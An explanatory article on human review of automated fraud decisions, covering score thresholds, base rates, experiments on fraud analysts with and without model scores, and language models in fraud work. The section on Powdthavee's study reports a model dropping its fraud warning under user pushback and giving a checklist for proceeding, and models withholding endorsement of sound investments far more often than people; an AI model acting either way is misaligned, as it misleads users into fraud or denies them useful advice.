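# Human review of automated fraud decisions: when an analyst's judgement is worth the delay

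## How is a payment or claim approved, refused or sent to a person?

Fraud detection means deciding, ideally before money or goods leave, whether the person requesting them is entitled to them. Banks, online shops and benefit agencies receive too many requests for people to review each one. In 2024, people made about 111 billion payments with cards issued in the European Economic Area, of which about 17 million were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. A statistical model therefore scores each request first, and software uses the score to approve or refuse most of them. The rest go to a fraud analyst, who judges whether the payment, order or claim is fraudulent.

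### One card order, from click to decision

Merchants have an obvious reason to keep the details of their fraud checks secret. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives unusually specific details from a large online merchant, provided in exchange for anonymity. The numbers come from one company in autumn 2019, but they let us follow an order through the whole process.

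When a customer clicks "buy", the merchant already has the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the rough location of the internet connection, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. Software then computes further facts from this information. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, gives the example of the number of transactions on the same card in the last hour, which tends to jump when a thief is testing a stolen card. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same system, reports that the merchant's model had 111 such features available.

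(Some of this raw material may be drying up. If an AI agent does the shopping and the customer never visits the site, location and device data may vanish, according to a speaker in The Paypers' *AI, agentic commerce and the future of fraud teams*. Banks have a related problem, which Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* describes: they now have to work out whether a person, an agent acting with that person's permission, or a fraudster is operating an account.)

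The features go into the model, in this case a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees fitted to past orders whose outcomes the merchant knows. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the order. The trees' combined output is a score from 0 to 1000, and a higher score means the order more closely resembles past fraud. The score is not a probability, so 550 does not mean a 55% chance of fraud. About 15% of the orders that scored between 500 and 617 were fraudulent.

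Next, the software compares the score with two thresholds. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the rule out formally, with $S$ for the score and $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_H$ for the lower and upper thresholds:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } S \le \lambda_L \\ \text{review} & \text{if } \lambda_L < S < \lambda_H \\ \text{block} & \text{if } S \ge \lambda_H \end{cases}$$

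At the merchant, the software automatically approved orders scoring below 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and refused those scoring 617 or more, which were 3.2%. Scores in between form the review band, where a person decides. Separate rules written for this merchant also sent 6.2% of orders to review even though their scores lay outside the band. Between a seventh and a fifth of all orders reached a person, depending on whether the first two percentages already exclude the orders that the rules caught.

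Rules can also end the process early. *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a merchant's system that instantly rejects some transactions that break a fixed policy. The bank that issued the card makes its own decision after the merchant does, and can decline an order that the merchant accepted.

Suppose our order scores 550. An analyst checks the addresses, the device and the card's history, then approves, refuses or escalates the order. Escalation means passing an uncertain case to a more senior reviewer, who may research the customer further or contact them. After talking to the merchant's analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that escalation adds ten minutes per order.

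Banks use a variant of this process. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a flow in which the score feeds into business and fraud rules, and suspicious payments are flagged for attention as alerts. Most alerts go to the customer's phone as a message or a prompt in the bank's app, so the customer is often the first person to review a suspicious payment. Analysts get the alerts that don't qualify for this route.

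### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a legitimate case treated as fraud, and a false negative is a fraudulent case treated as legitimate. The two errors do different damage, and Amarasinghe and colleagues tried to estimate what each costs the merchant.

If a fraudulent $100 order is approved, the real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back, while the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Over time, fraudsters also notice lax checks and come back, and processors penalise merchants with high fraud rates. The researchers put the total cost at $300, three times the value of the order.

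If the order is honest and the merchant refuses it, the customer may pay with another card, or may give up. The researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale. They also assumed a 10% chance of losing the customer for good, with that customer's future business worth three times the order. That makes

$$0.5 \times \$100 + 0.1 \times \$300 = \$80.$$

On these figures, one missed fraud costs as much as nearly four wrongly refused orders of the same size. The figures are uncertain because the 50% is a guess, as the data could not show how often a refused customer buys anyway, and the penalty for missed fraud is based on what the analysts told the researchers. A merchant with less loyal customers would get a different ratio.

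### Why most flagged customers are honest

The number of errors of each kind that a system makes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in a group that are fraudulent. For payments, this rate is very low. The EBA and ECB put it at 0.015% of card payments by number in 2024, and at 0.068% of remote card payments, which are mostly online purchases.

If that last figure is rounded up to 1 in 1,000, a shop with a million orders would have 1,000 fraudulent ones and 999,000 honest ones. A good model might flag 90% of the fraudulent orders and only 1% of the honest ones. It would then flag 900 fraudulent orders, but also 9,990 honest ones, because there are so many more honest orders. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged orders would be fraudulent, or about one for every eleven honest orders.

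This model is right about 99% of all orders. (A "model" that approves everything would be right about 99.9% of them, which is why overall accuracy is a poor guide here.)

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of frauds that the model flags and $f$ the share of honest cases that it flags, then the fraudulent share of the flagged cases is

$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When $b$ is small, the fraudulent share of flagged orders depends much more on $f$ than on how many frauds the model catches. Catching every fraud would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting false flags from 1% of honest orders to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A lower base rate reduces the share. Fraud affects roughly 1 in 10,000 payments in Ireland, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), and at that rate the original model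 would flag 111 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

Refusing every flagged order would turn away eleven good customers for every fraudster stopped, which is a large part of the reason for having a review band. Scoring concentrates the fraud, so analysts don't have to search through every order. But at the merchant's 15% fraud rate, an analyst working through the band still met between five and six honest orders for each fraudulent one.

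### Who made the payment?

The cases so far have involved a stranger using somebody else's card. This is unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. In an authorised scam, the account holder is deceived into making the payment. British sources call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and European statistics call it "manipulation of the payer".

Whether a fraud is authorised or unauthorised depends on who makes the payment, and the victim may be deceived in either case. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, describes criminals who talk customers into revealing a one-time passcode and then use it to load the card into a digital wallet. This fraud is unauthorised because the criminal makes the payments.

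In Britain in 2025, authorised scams made up 6% of fraud cases but 45% of the money lost. UK Finance counted 248,070 authorised cases with losses of £576.4 million, about £2,320 a case, and 3.81 million unauthorised cases with losses of £703.4 million, about £184 a case. The split also varies by means of payment. In the EBA and ECB's data, fraudsters placed the order themselves in about nine-tenths of card fraud by value, whereas manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

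A stolen card leaves traces such as a new device, a strange address or a burst of purchases. Scams are harder to detect because the real customer logs in from their usual phone with the right password. UK Finance adds that investment scams often begin with small payments, which don't look unusual and make the larger ones that follow harder to spot. It also says that victims who trust the payee tend to carry on despite warnings.

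### Where people can stand in the system

The analyst in the review band is the most visible person involved, but "human oversight" also covers other jobs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It notes that this can happen at the design stage, in real time or after the decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, breaks oversight down into specific powers.

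One kind of authority is the power to decide a single case, as the merchant's analysts do. Under the checklist, the job description should state this power explicitly and the override button should be easy to reach.

A fraud-operations manager, the reader Deng writes for, decides which cases the analysts get by choosing the ranges of scores on which software may act alone. The merchant's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers also give frequent guidance on the current goal, and that the expected pace of review can change around Black Friday. The power to halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal, also belongs at the management level. The checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority.

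Other people hear complaints after the decision. Under the checklist, those affected should have an appeal route they can actually use, and their feedback should reach the next version of the system.

These jobs can't substitute for one another. Suppose a new trick makes fraudulent orders score around 300. The merchant's analysts could work flawlessly and still stop none of them, because they don't see orders with that score unless a separate rule selects them. The first sign of trouble would be cardholders disputing charges, and the remedy would be to move a threshold, add a rule or call a halt. Similarly, an honest customer whose order scores 650 is refused without human review and can reach a person only by complaining.

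The checklist also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production. This applies more to a system whose mistakes people must keep correcting than to one designed to send them cases within a set range of scores, though the second could plausibly become the first.

### Other decisions, other clocks

A card order needs a quick decision, while the customer is waiting for the goods, but evidence of whether it was fraudulent arrives later. Deng notes that this evidence comes through disputes, investigations, law enforcement or chargebacks (forced returns of payments to cardholders). A refused order produces no dispute, so the merchant may never find out whether the refusal was right. Often the records show only what an investigator concluded, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out, and the next model is trained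 on those records. Scams can take even longer to discover, and UK Finance says that victims of investment and romance fraud sometimes need years to realise what has happened.

Who pays for a missed fraud also varies. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore 38% of fraud losses on card payments in 2024, but around 85% on credit transfers. Britain has shifted much of the burden for credit transfers onto payment firms, which have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud since 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). UK Finance reports that victims got back 88% of the losses within the reimbursement scheme's scope in its first year.

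Money-laundering checks look for people who pass criminal proceeds through accounts to disguise where the money came from. A system monitors transactions and raises alerts, which experts then review (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023, *FiFAR*). The review usually happens after the payment has gone through, to decide whether to report the customer to the authorities. The bank may never hear whether the money was criminal, so often an alert can only be checked against another reviewer's opinion. A missed launderer harms the public, and the bank too if a regulator fines it. An innocent customer can lose their account because of a false alarm. *FiFAR* describes a similar harm in fraud checks on new accounts, where a false positive can leave someone unable to open a bank account or get credit.

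There is normally time to ask questions about a benefit claim. The EDPS gives the example of an automated eligibility check that should refer a claim to a member of staff when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared, or when no document proves the claimant's hardship. Whether a claimant qualified depends on the legal rules and the paperwork, and a wrong claim is fraud only if it was intentional, since people also misreport their income by mistake. A missed fraud costs public money. A false positive can leave a household without money for rent or food, and the household has no equivalent of trying another card after a declined payment.

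These are all examples of adversarial classification, which means sorting cases into classes when some of the people behind them change their behaviour to avoid detection. A fraudster whose order is refused can try again with a smaller sum, a different address or a better story, so later frauds depend partly on which ones the system has already stopped.

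## How well do professional fraud analysts do with and without a model's score?

An analyst working through the review band normally sees the model's score beside the order. It is difficult to test properly whether the score helps, because the test needs professional analysts, real orders and each order's eventual outcome. Researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, have run such a test twice with university partners. Both times, the same three professional analysts reviewed past orders from the anonymous merchant described above. Jesus and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, while Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded a year later that it made them faster and more accurate.

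### The first experiment: half the orders fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues drew 1,300 orders from the review band in November 2019. They resampled the orders so that fraud made up about half of the test, instead of the usual 15%. The analysts could approve or refuse each order.

In the first stage, the analysts reviewed 200 orders using only each order's details and history. In the second, they reviewed another 200 and also saw the model's score. In the third, they saw the score and an explanation of it, which listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

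Three standard methods produced the explanations, each for 300 orders. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order and fits a simple model to how the score changes. SHAP divides the score among the features according to how much each one adds in different combinations with the others. TreeInterpreter follows the order down each decision tree and adds up how far each question moved the prediction.

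With the details alone, the analysts decided 62% of the orders correctly and took 59.5 seconds on average. With the score they took 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, though the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts missed most of the fraud in every stage, catching 36% of it with the details alone, 25% with the score, and between 26% and 31% with explanations.

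The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the eleven-point drop suggests. The p-value was 0.08, meaning that if the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Both teams treated anything below 10% as significant, whereas the usual limit is 5%. The second stage also had slightly more fraud. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 orders in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second, and analysts who approve most orders will score worse on the group with more fraud. With an even mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders in both stages, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 53%, or about seven points instead of eleven.

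The analysts also agreed less with one another once they had the score. On orders that all three reviewed, pairs of analysts gave the same answer 77% of the time with the details alone and 63% of the time with the score. The lower figure is no better than chance, given how often they approved orders. However, all three reviewed only about an eighth of the orders, and the researchers suspected that the small sample had exaggerated the difference.

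### The second experiment: the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, thought the artificial mix might have distorted the result. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 orders for each version of the test, and let the analysts escalate orders as they would at work. No analyst saw an order they had reviewed in the first experiment.

The team also added two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's full set. The other listed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the card number. If real explanations help because of what they contain, they should help more than either placebo.

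| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest orders refused | Approved | Escalated | Average time | Percent Dollar Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 71.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 80.8% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 83.1% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 81.7% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0 |
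| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 85.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 85.5% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0 |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 85.8% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, to 82% (p = 0.03). Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing fewer honest orders, 12% instead of 18.7%. The analysts caught about 49% of the fraud with or without the score. Their accuracy with the score was still below the 85% that approving every order would have achieved.

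Roughly four-fifths of the time saved with the score came from analysts escalating fewer orders, about 11 out of 500 instead of 30. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst always reaches the right answer on an escalated order, and they added their estimated ten minutes to the total for each one. Escalation therefore accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds per order with the details alone, and 13 of the 51 with the score. The analysts' own working time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

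Fewer escalations still save money, because senior analysts' time is expensive. But the estimated saving is based on a few dozen decisions and assumes ten minutes for each. It also assumes the analysts were right to keep those orders rather than escalate them. They felt more confident with the score, giving their decision the top confidence rating 24% of the time, compared with 12% without it.

### Why did better accuracy save so little money?

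Accuracy treats a refused $20 order and a missed $2,000 fraud as equal mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted a measure closer to what the merchant cares about, so they defined Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) as the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. It uses the costs introduced earlier, which were 0.8 times an order's value for refusing an honest customer and 3 times its value for approving a fraud. An honest order that goes through is worth 4 times its value, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future business. That gives

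$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{refused}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{honest}}} \times 100,$$

where $V_{\text{refused}}$ is the total value of the honest orders that analysts refused, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of the frauds that they approved, and $V_{\text{honest}}$ is the value of all the honest orders under review. (The paper prints the weight on missed fraud as −3 to mark it as a loss. The formula adds up losses, so the weight has to enter as 3. Otherwise missing a fraud would improve the result.)

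Suppose the analysts review 1,000 orders of $100 each, of which 150 are fraudulent and 850 honest. Perfect decisions would earn 850 × $400 = $340,000. With only the order details, the analysts refuse 159 honest orders, costing about $12,700, and miss 77 frauds, costing about $23,100. When they also see the score, they refuse 102 honest orders, costing about $8,200, and miss 76 frauds, costing about $22,800.

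With the score, the total loss falls from about $35,800 to $31,000, or from 10.5% to 9.1% of possible revenue. The reported figures, for real orders of varying value, were 9.5% and 8.9%, and the difference was not significant. Most of the loss comes from missed fraud, which the score hardly changed. Catching 15 more of the 150 frauds would have saved as much as sparing those 57 honest customers.

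The weights are partly guesses, so the researchers tried many combinations. They varied the cost of a missed fraud from 1 to 6 times the order's value, the chance of losing the sale from 30% to 60%, and the customer's future worth from 0 to 5 times that value. No combination produced a significant difference in PDR between any two versions of the test.

The score may still make a financial difference. With 500 orders and a 15% fraud rate, each version contained only about 75 frauds, so the 49% catch rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the difference between two versions has a margin of about 16. A 16-point change in the catch rate would move PDR by about 2 points in the worked example, more than the whole saving from fewer refusals. The experiment was large enough to show that analysts refused fewer honest orders when they had the score, but too small to show how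 the score affected the number of frauds they missed, which is the costlier error.

### Explanations made analysts surer

Analysts did no better on PDR or accuracy with explanations than with the score alone, and placebo explanations worked about as well as real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down significantly. But analysts were sure of their decision more often with explanations (36% of the time with LIME, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 27% with SHAP) than with the score alone (24%). LIME raised confidence the most and had the worst PDR, although the difference in PDR could easily be chance.

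The analysts rated the placebo explanations as much poorer information, but they escalated orders no more often when shown one, so their doubts about the explanation had no visible effect on how they handled the order.

In the table, analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone, between 38% and 41% with a real explanation, and only 30% with irrelevant facts. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between the real explanations and the score alone, and with so few frauds a ten-point gap could well be chance. The gap for irrelevant facts, roughly 22 frauds caught instead of 37, is harder to attribute to chance, although one such gap is less surprising among so many comparisons. The results show no detectable benefit from explanations, but they don't rule out some harm.

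The interviews afterwards suggest why the lists helped so little. One analyst ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result, while another took longer because they checked each explanation against the order's details. The researchers also suspected that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, in which case analysts would learn little from its reasons. The analysts asked for practical changes, such as a record of how reliable an explanation had been on past orders, and a single window that showed the important facts without scrolling.

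### Why did the two experiments disagree?

Amarasinghe and colleagues blame the design of the first experiment, especially its 50% fraud rate. The fraud rate does explain much of the difference in the level of accuracy. If we apply the first experiment's error rates to a group with 15% fraud, accuracy with the details alone rises from 62% to 77%, almost exactly what the second experiment found.

But this arithmetic doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. On the same 15% basis, the first experiment's accuracy with the score would be 72%, five points below the figure for the details alone. Applying the second experiment's error rates to an even mix gives an accuracy of 65% without the score and 69% with it. Neither adjustment reverses the score's effect, so either the analysts used the score differently the second time or chance played a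 large part.

The analysts may have used the score differently than they would in normal work, because resampling changed the link between score and risk. An order with a score of 550 is normally probably honest, and analysts with experience of the system will have learned this. In the first experiment, the same score came with roughly even odds of fraud, so their experience was misleading. They also had to guess on orders that they would normally have escalated. These explanations would fit better if the score had only made the analysts more lenient, but they also refused a slightly larger share of the honest orders with the score (19.6%) than without it (15.7%).

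Chance is a more plausible explanation for the reversal than the second paper suggests. The first experiment had only 200 orders per stage, a p-value of 0.08 and an unlucky difference in the mix of orders. The second used two and a half times as many orders and was much closer to the real job, so it's the better guide if one has to choose. Showing that the fraud rate caused the reversal would take a third experiment in which only the fraud rate changed.

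The second experiment shares a weakness with the first. All three analysts worked through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the score can't be separated from the effects of practice, fatigue and growing familiarity with the task. The approval rate rose from 72% in the first stage to 81% in the second and between 82% and 86% in the third, with the highest rates in the two placebo versions that came last. The irrelevant facts listed in those versions gave analysts no reason to approve more orders, which suggests that they were becoming more lenient anyway. If so, some of the reduction in false positives that appeared with the score would have happened without it.

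The study also included only three analysts, who were all that were available for the work. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for differences between them, but hundreds of decisions by three people may not show how other analysts would perform. The analysts also didn't get the feedback on their mistakes that they would receive in a real job, and one of them found the experiment much less stressful than live review because there were fewer orders to get through.

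### Would the model have done better alone?

Neither paper, appendices included, reports results for the model deciding alone, so neither experiment shows whether the analysts did better than the model. The analysts do seem to have done better than simply approving or refusing every order. In the worked example above, analysts with the score lost 9.1% of possible revenue, compared with 13.2% if every order in the band had been approved and 20% if every order had been refused.

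A better test would compare the analysts with a single threshold inside the band, with the software approving every order that scored below, say, 560 and refusing the rest. The researchers had the scores and the outcomes, so they could have calculated the threshold's PDR without more work from the analysts. A PDR close to 9% would have meant that the merchant was paying for reviews that added almost nothing, while one near 13% would have meant that the analysts were contributing a lot that the model couldn't.

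Reviewing only this band is a hard test for both analysts and the model, because it contains the orders the model had failed to sort. Their scores are so close together that they give an analyst little information. Analysts and the model would probably both do better on orders from the whole range.

A field experiment in Senegal compared tax professionals with an algorithm. Tax inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme, and a transparent risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, report that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion and were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. An earlier version of the same work, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so the size of the difference is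 much less certain than its direction.

The inspectors were choosing whom to investigate, not judging cases that a model had already flagged. They also had local knowledge to supplement thin official data, whereas an online merchant has rich data for its model and analysts who rarely know the customer. Even so, the researchers estimated that a machine-learning model would have increased the amount of evasion detected only moderately, so we shouldn't assume that an algorithm outperforms people where the two haven't been compared.

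### Newer studies measure something else

The two merchant experiments are dated. They used orders from 2019, a random forest and explanations presented as short lists, while reviewers today may get a written analysis from a language model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 involve working reviewers, but none repeats the basic comparison of reviewers' decisions on similar cases with and without a score, checked against the true outcomes.

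*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 37 participants made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of which contained real card payments. Everyone saw the model's score, and the researchers randomly varied whether an explanation came with it and which of eight versions of SHAP produced the explanation. Randomising removes the problem of the fixed order. The study also confirms that order matters, because participants became much faster, but no more accurate, as they reviewed more cases.

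None of the eight explanations improved accuracy, and three significantly raised confidence. These results match what the three analysts did in 2022, but come from a larger group and a sounder design. The estimates are still rough. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the central estimates of their accuracy with one would range from about 75% to 83% across the eight versions.

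The score's accuracy mattered far more. One step up on the study's scale of score error cut the odds of a correct decision to about a fifth of what they were. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right 43% of the time. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but cases the model scores wrongly may also mislead people who haven't seen the score. The study had no group that saw only the data, so it can't separate these two explanations.

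Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts. They were about 12% faster than the others on a typical case but no more accurate. This was a weak test of their experience, because four of the five datasets were about subjects such as loans, incomes and pregnancy risks, where knowing about fraud is little help.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a month's live trial at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, of a model for detecting money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the three full-time analysts can investigate about 100. They confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% of those from the old rules, and alerts rose from 211 a month to 302.

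The bank was evidently sending its analysts better cases, but the results don't show whether the analysts judged them better, because the analysts' own verdicts were the measure of success. Each alert came with a paragraph from a language model giving the reasons for suspicion. If that text made analysts more willing to confirm alerts, the confirmation rate would rise even if the bank caught no more mules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the text may influence judgement. When they compared three language models on 20 confirmed cases, the common errors included overstating how much a feature had contributed to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten.

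The bank had first shown its analysts SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret, and the written summaries did solve that problem. The merchant's reviewers had slowed down in a similar way in 2022.

Faster review was also the main result at the Chinese retailer JD.com. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports a randomised live test in which 80% of cases came with an analysis from a language model and the rest with a standard text built from the older models' most important features. Average review time fell from 15.24 minutes to 3.13. The share of analyses that the experts accepted rose from 31% to 82%.

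Those are very large effects, and the randomisation makes them more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. But acceptance measures how often reviewers agree with the machine. A reviewer who accepts more and spends a fifth of the time may have much better information or may have stopped checking, and only the true outcomes of the cases could show which. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds a similar gap in the evidence elsewhere. One system it reviews carried out 500 card-fraud investigations without any reported comparison with human analysts.

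Anyone who needs a figure for analysts' accuracy may therefore have to assume one. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes that analysts refuse 85% of fraudulent payments when a criminal has taken over the account, but only 55% when the criminal has manipulated the customer into paying. It also assumes a false-positive rate of 3% and a median review time of six minutes, for which its developers had no public source. They warn that every staffing result depends on these assumptions. Reviewing instant payments differs from reviewing online orders, but the 3% looks optimistic, because the only professionals whose errors anyone has measured in this way wrongly refused 12% of honest orders, even with the model's score.

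## How do language models compare with people at recognising fraud?

The merchant's analysts caught about half of the fraud they reviewed. One large experiment tested whether language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do better than people, but at a different job from the analysts', advising someone who is thinking of investing. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) gave the same written investment offers to seven models and 1,201 members of the American public.

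### Twelve offers, half of them fraudulent

Three of the twelve offers were ordinary low-risk products, such as a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Three were risky but legal, such as a fund of high-yield "junk" bonds. The other six were frauds. Two promised returns that no honest investment could produce, including a cryptocurrency trading bot that supposedly made 15% every month. Two were familiar types of scam, such as plots of land that would supposedly soar in value once they got planning permission. The last two were subtler, and one resembled Bernard Madoff's fund, with steady returns of 12% a year through two market crashes and an auditor whose credentials nobody could check.

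Each model discussed each offer 40 times, for a total of 3,360 conversations. The investor asked for an honest opinion in half of them and was already keen on the offer in the other half. Each human participant read a single offer and replied as a knowledgeable adviser would.

| Type of offer | People who endorsed it | Model replies that endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |
| Risky but legal | 41.1% | 0.5% |
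| Low-risk | 78.3% | 44.1% |

In 1,680 conversations, the models never endorsed a fraud in their first reply. The conversations covered only six frauds, so this result is less impressive than the sample size makes it look. The investor's enthusiasm made almost no difference to people or models, although Powdthavee had expected it to make the models more agreeable.

The bottom row shows that the models were also more cautious than people about sound offers. Suppose someone asks about 100 offers, of which 10 are fraudulent and 90 are as sound as the index fund. At these rates, human advisers would endorse one or two of the frauds and fail to recommend about 20 of the sound offers. The models would endorse none of the frauds but fail to recommend about 50 of the sound offers. For each fraud endorsement avoided, roughly 22 more sound offers would go without a recommendation. If half the offers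 were fraudulent, that figure would be between two and three.

Withholding an endorsement is much milder than raising a false alarm, however. The models gave almost no warnings about the low-risk funds, while their warnings about the frauds averaged about 4.6 on a five-point scale. The scoring also made endorsements less likely, because a reply that told the investor to consult a professional first didn't count as one, and chatbots habitually give that advice. The models did better at telling fraud from non-fraud than the 44% suggests, but worse at giving useful financial advice than the 0% suggests.

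### Who drops the warning under pressure?

After the first reply, the investor pushed back, for instance by claiming to have done the research or mentioning other people who had invested. Of the people who had warned about a fraud, 16% to 26% reported dropping the warning, depending on how obvious the fraud was. For the models, the range was 0% to 8%.

The size of this gap is uncertain because Powdthavee measured the two groups differently. People rated their own replies, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model and one of the seven tested, rated the models' replies. When GPT-4o also rated the people's replies, the share of those advising a keen investor who dropped their warnings was between 4% and 12%, compared with 16% to 17% by their own reports. Powdthavee prefers the self-reports because 29% of people's second replies were off-topic, too short or otherwise unusable. That is a fair reason, but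 the unusable replies also suggest that many participants had lost interest by then, whereas a real adviser might not have.

The models differed widely, which their average doesn't show. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points out of 5 when the investor pushed back, and in one conversation about the Madoff-like fund it dropped its warning and supplied a checklist for going ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash warned slightly more strongly under pressure, though Gemini's initial warnings about the subtler frauds were weaker than the other models'. A model reversed its position and endorsed a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 later replies.

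The other models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3. Newer models have superseded all seven. The newer models have little room to improve on frauds this clear, so it would be more useful to retest whether they are still so reluctant to recommend an index fund.

### Why a written offer is easier than a live case

The members of the public missed about 14% of the frauds, whereas the merchant's professional analysts missed about 51% in the better of their two experiments. This difference is mostly because the written offers were much easier to judge, so it doesn't show that the public is better than professionals at recognising fraud.

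The offers in the experiment included the evidence needed to judge them. According to its description, the trading bot has anonymous operators, has never had a losing month and is not registered with any major regulator. A bank's analyst looking at a payment to the same scheme might see an amount, an unfamiliar payee and a customer using their normal phone. Most of the difficulty is in finding out what the payment is for, which wasn't necessary in the experiment.

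Powdthavee also built the frauds to match types that financial regulators have described in public warnings. This gives each offer a clear right answer, but the language models' training text probably included many such warnings. Half of the offers were fraudulent, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 online card payments. An adviser who was suspicious of everything would do well in the experiment but would be useless in a payments team, because almost all the payments they flagged would be legitimate.

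Of the participants, 78% scored four or five out of five on a financial literacy test, but they weren't trained advisers or fraud analysts. Powdthavee leaves open how the models would compare with licensed advisers. The results are most relevant to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or an untrained relative about an investment, and they are good evidence for choosing the chatbot.

### What does an agent do with an alert?

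Banks are introducing language models into fraud and anti-money-laundering work mostly as agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it request information, read the result, and then either choose what to request next or give an answer.

FIS, an American banking software company, offers an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes how the agent handles a money-laundering alert. It first compares the alert with the customer's type, history and expected behaviour, to distinguish a shop's usual seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits kept just below the reporting threshold. It then gathers the evidence and writes a summary that links each statement to a record, document or cheque image. Finally, it recommends an outcome, which an analyst must confirm before the case can close.

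Much of the agent's appeal is that it gathers data for analysts. FIS cites an estimate that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data before analysing it. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, expects it to cut the time for a first review by more than 90%, but this is a projection.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether an agent could draw the right conclusions from the records it fetched. The agent received cases that a conventional fraud model had given middling scores, much like those in a review band. It could look up the transaction's details, the model's score and the features that had most affected it, the activity of the accounts involved, and how closely the case resembled past cases with known outcomes. It then gave a verdict and its reasons.

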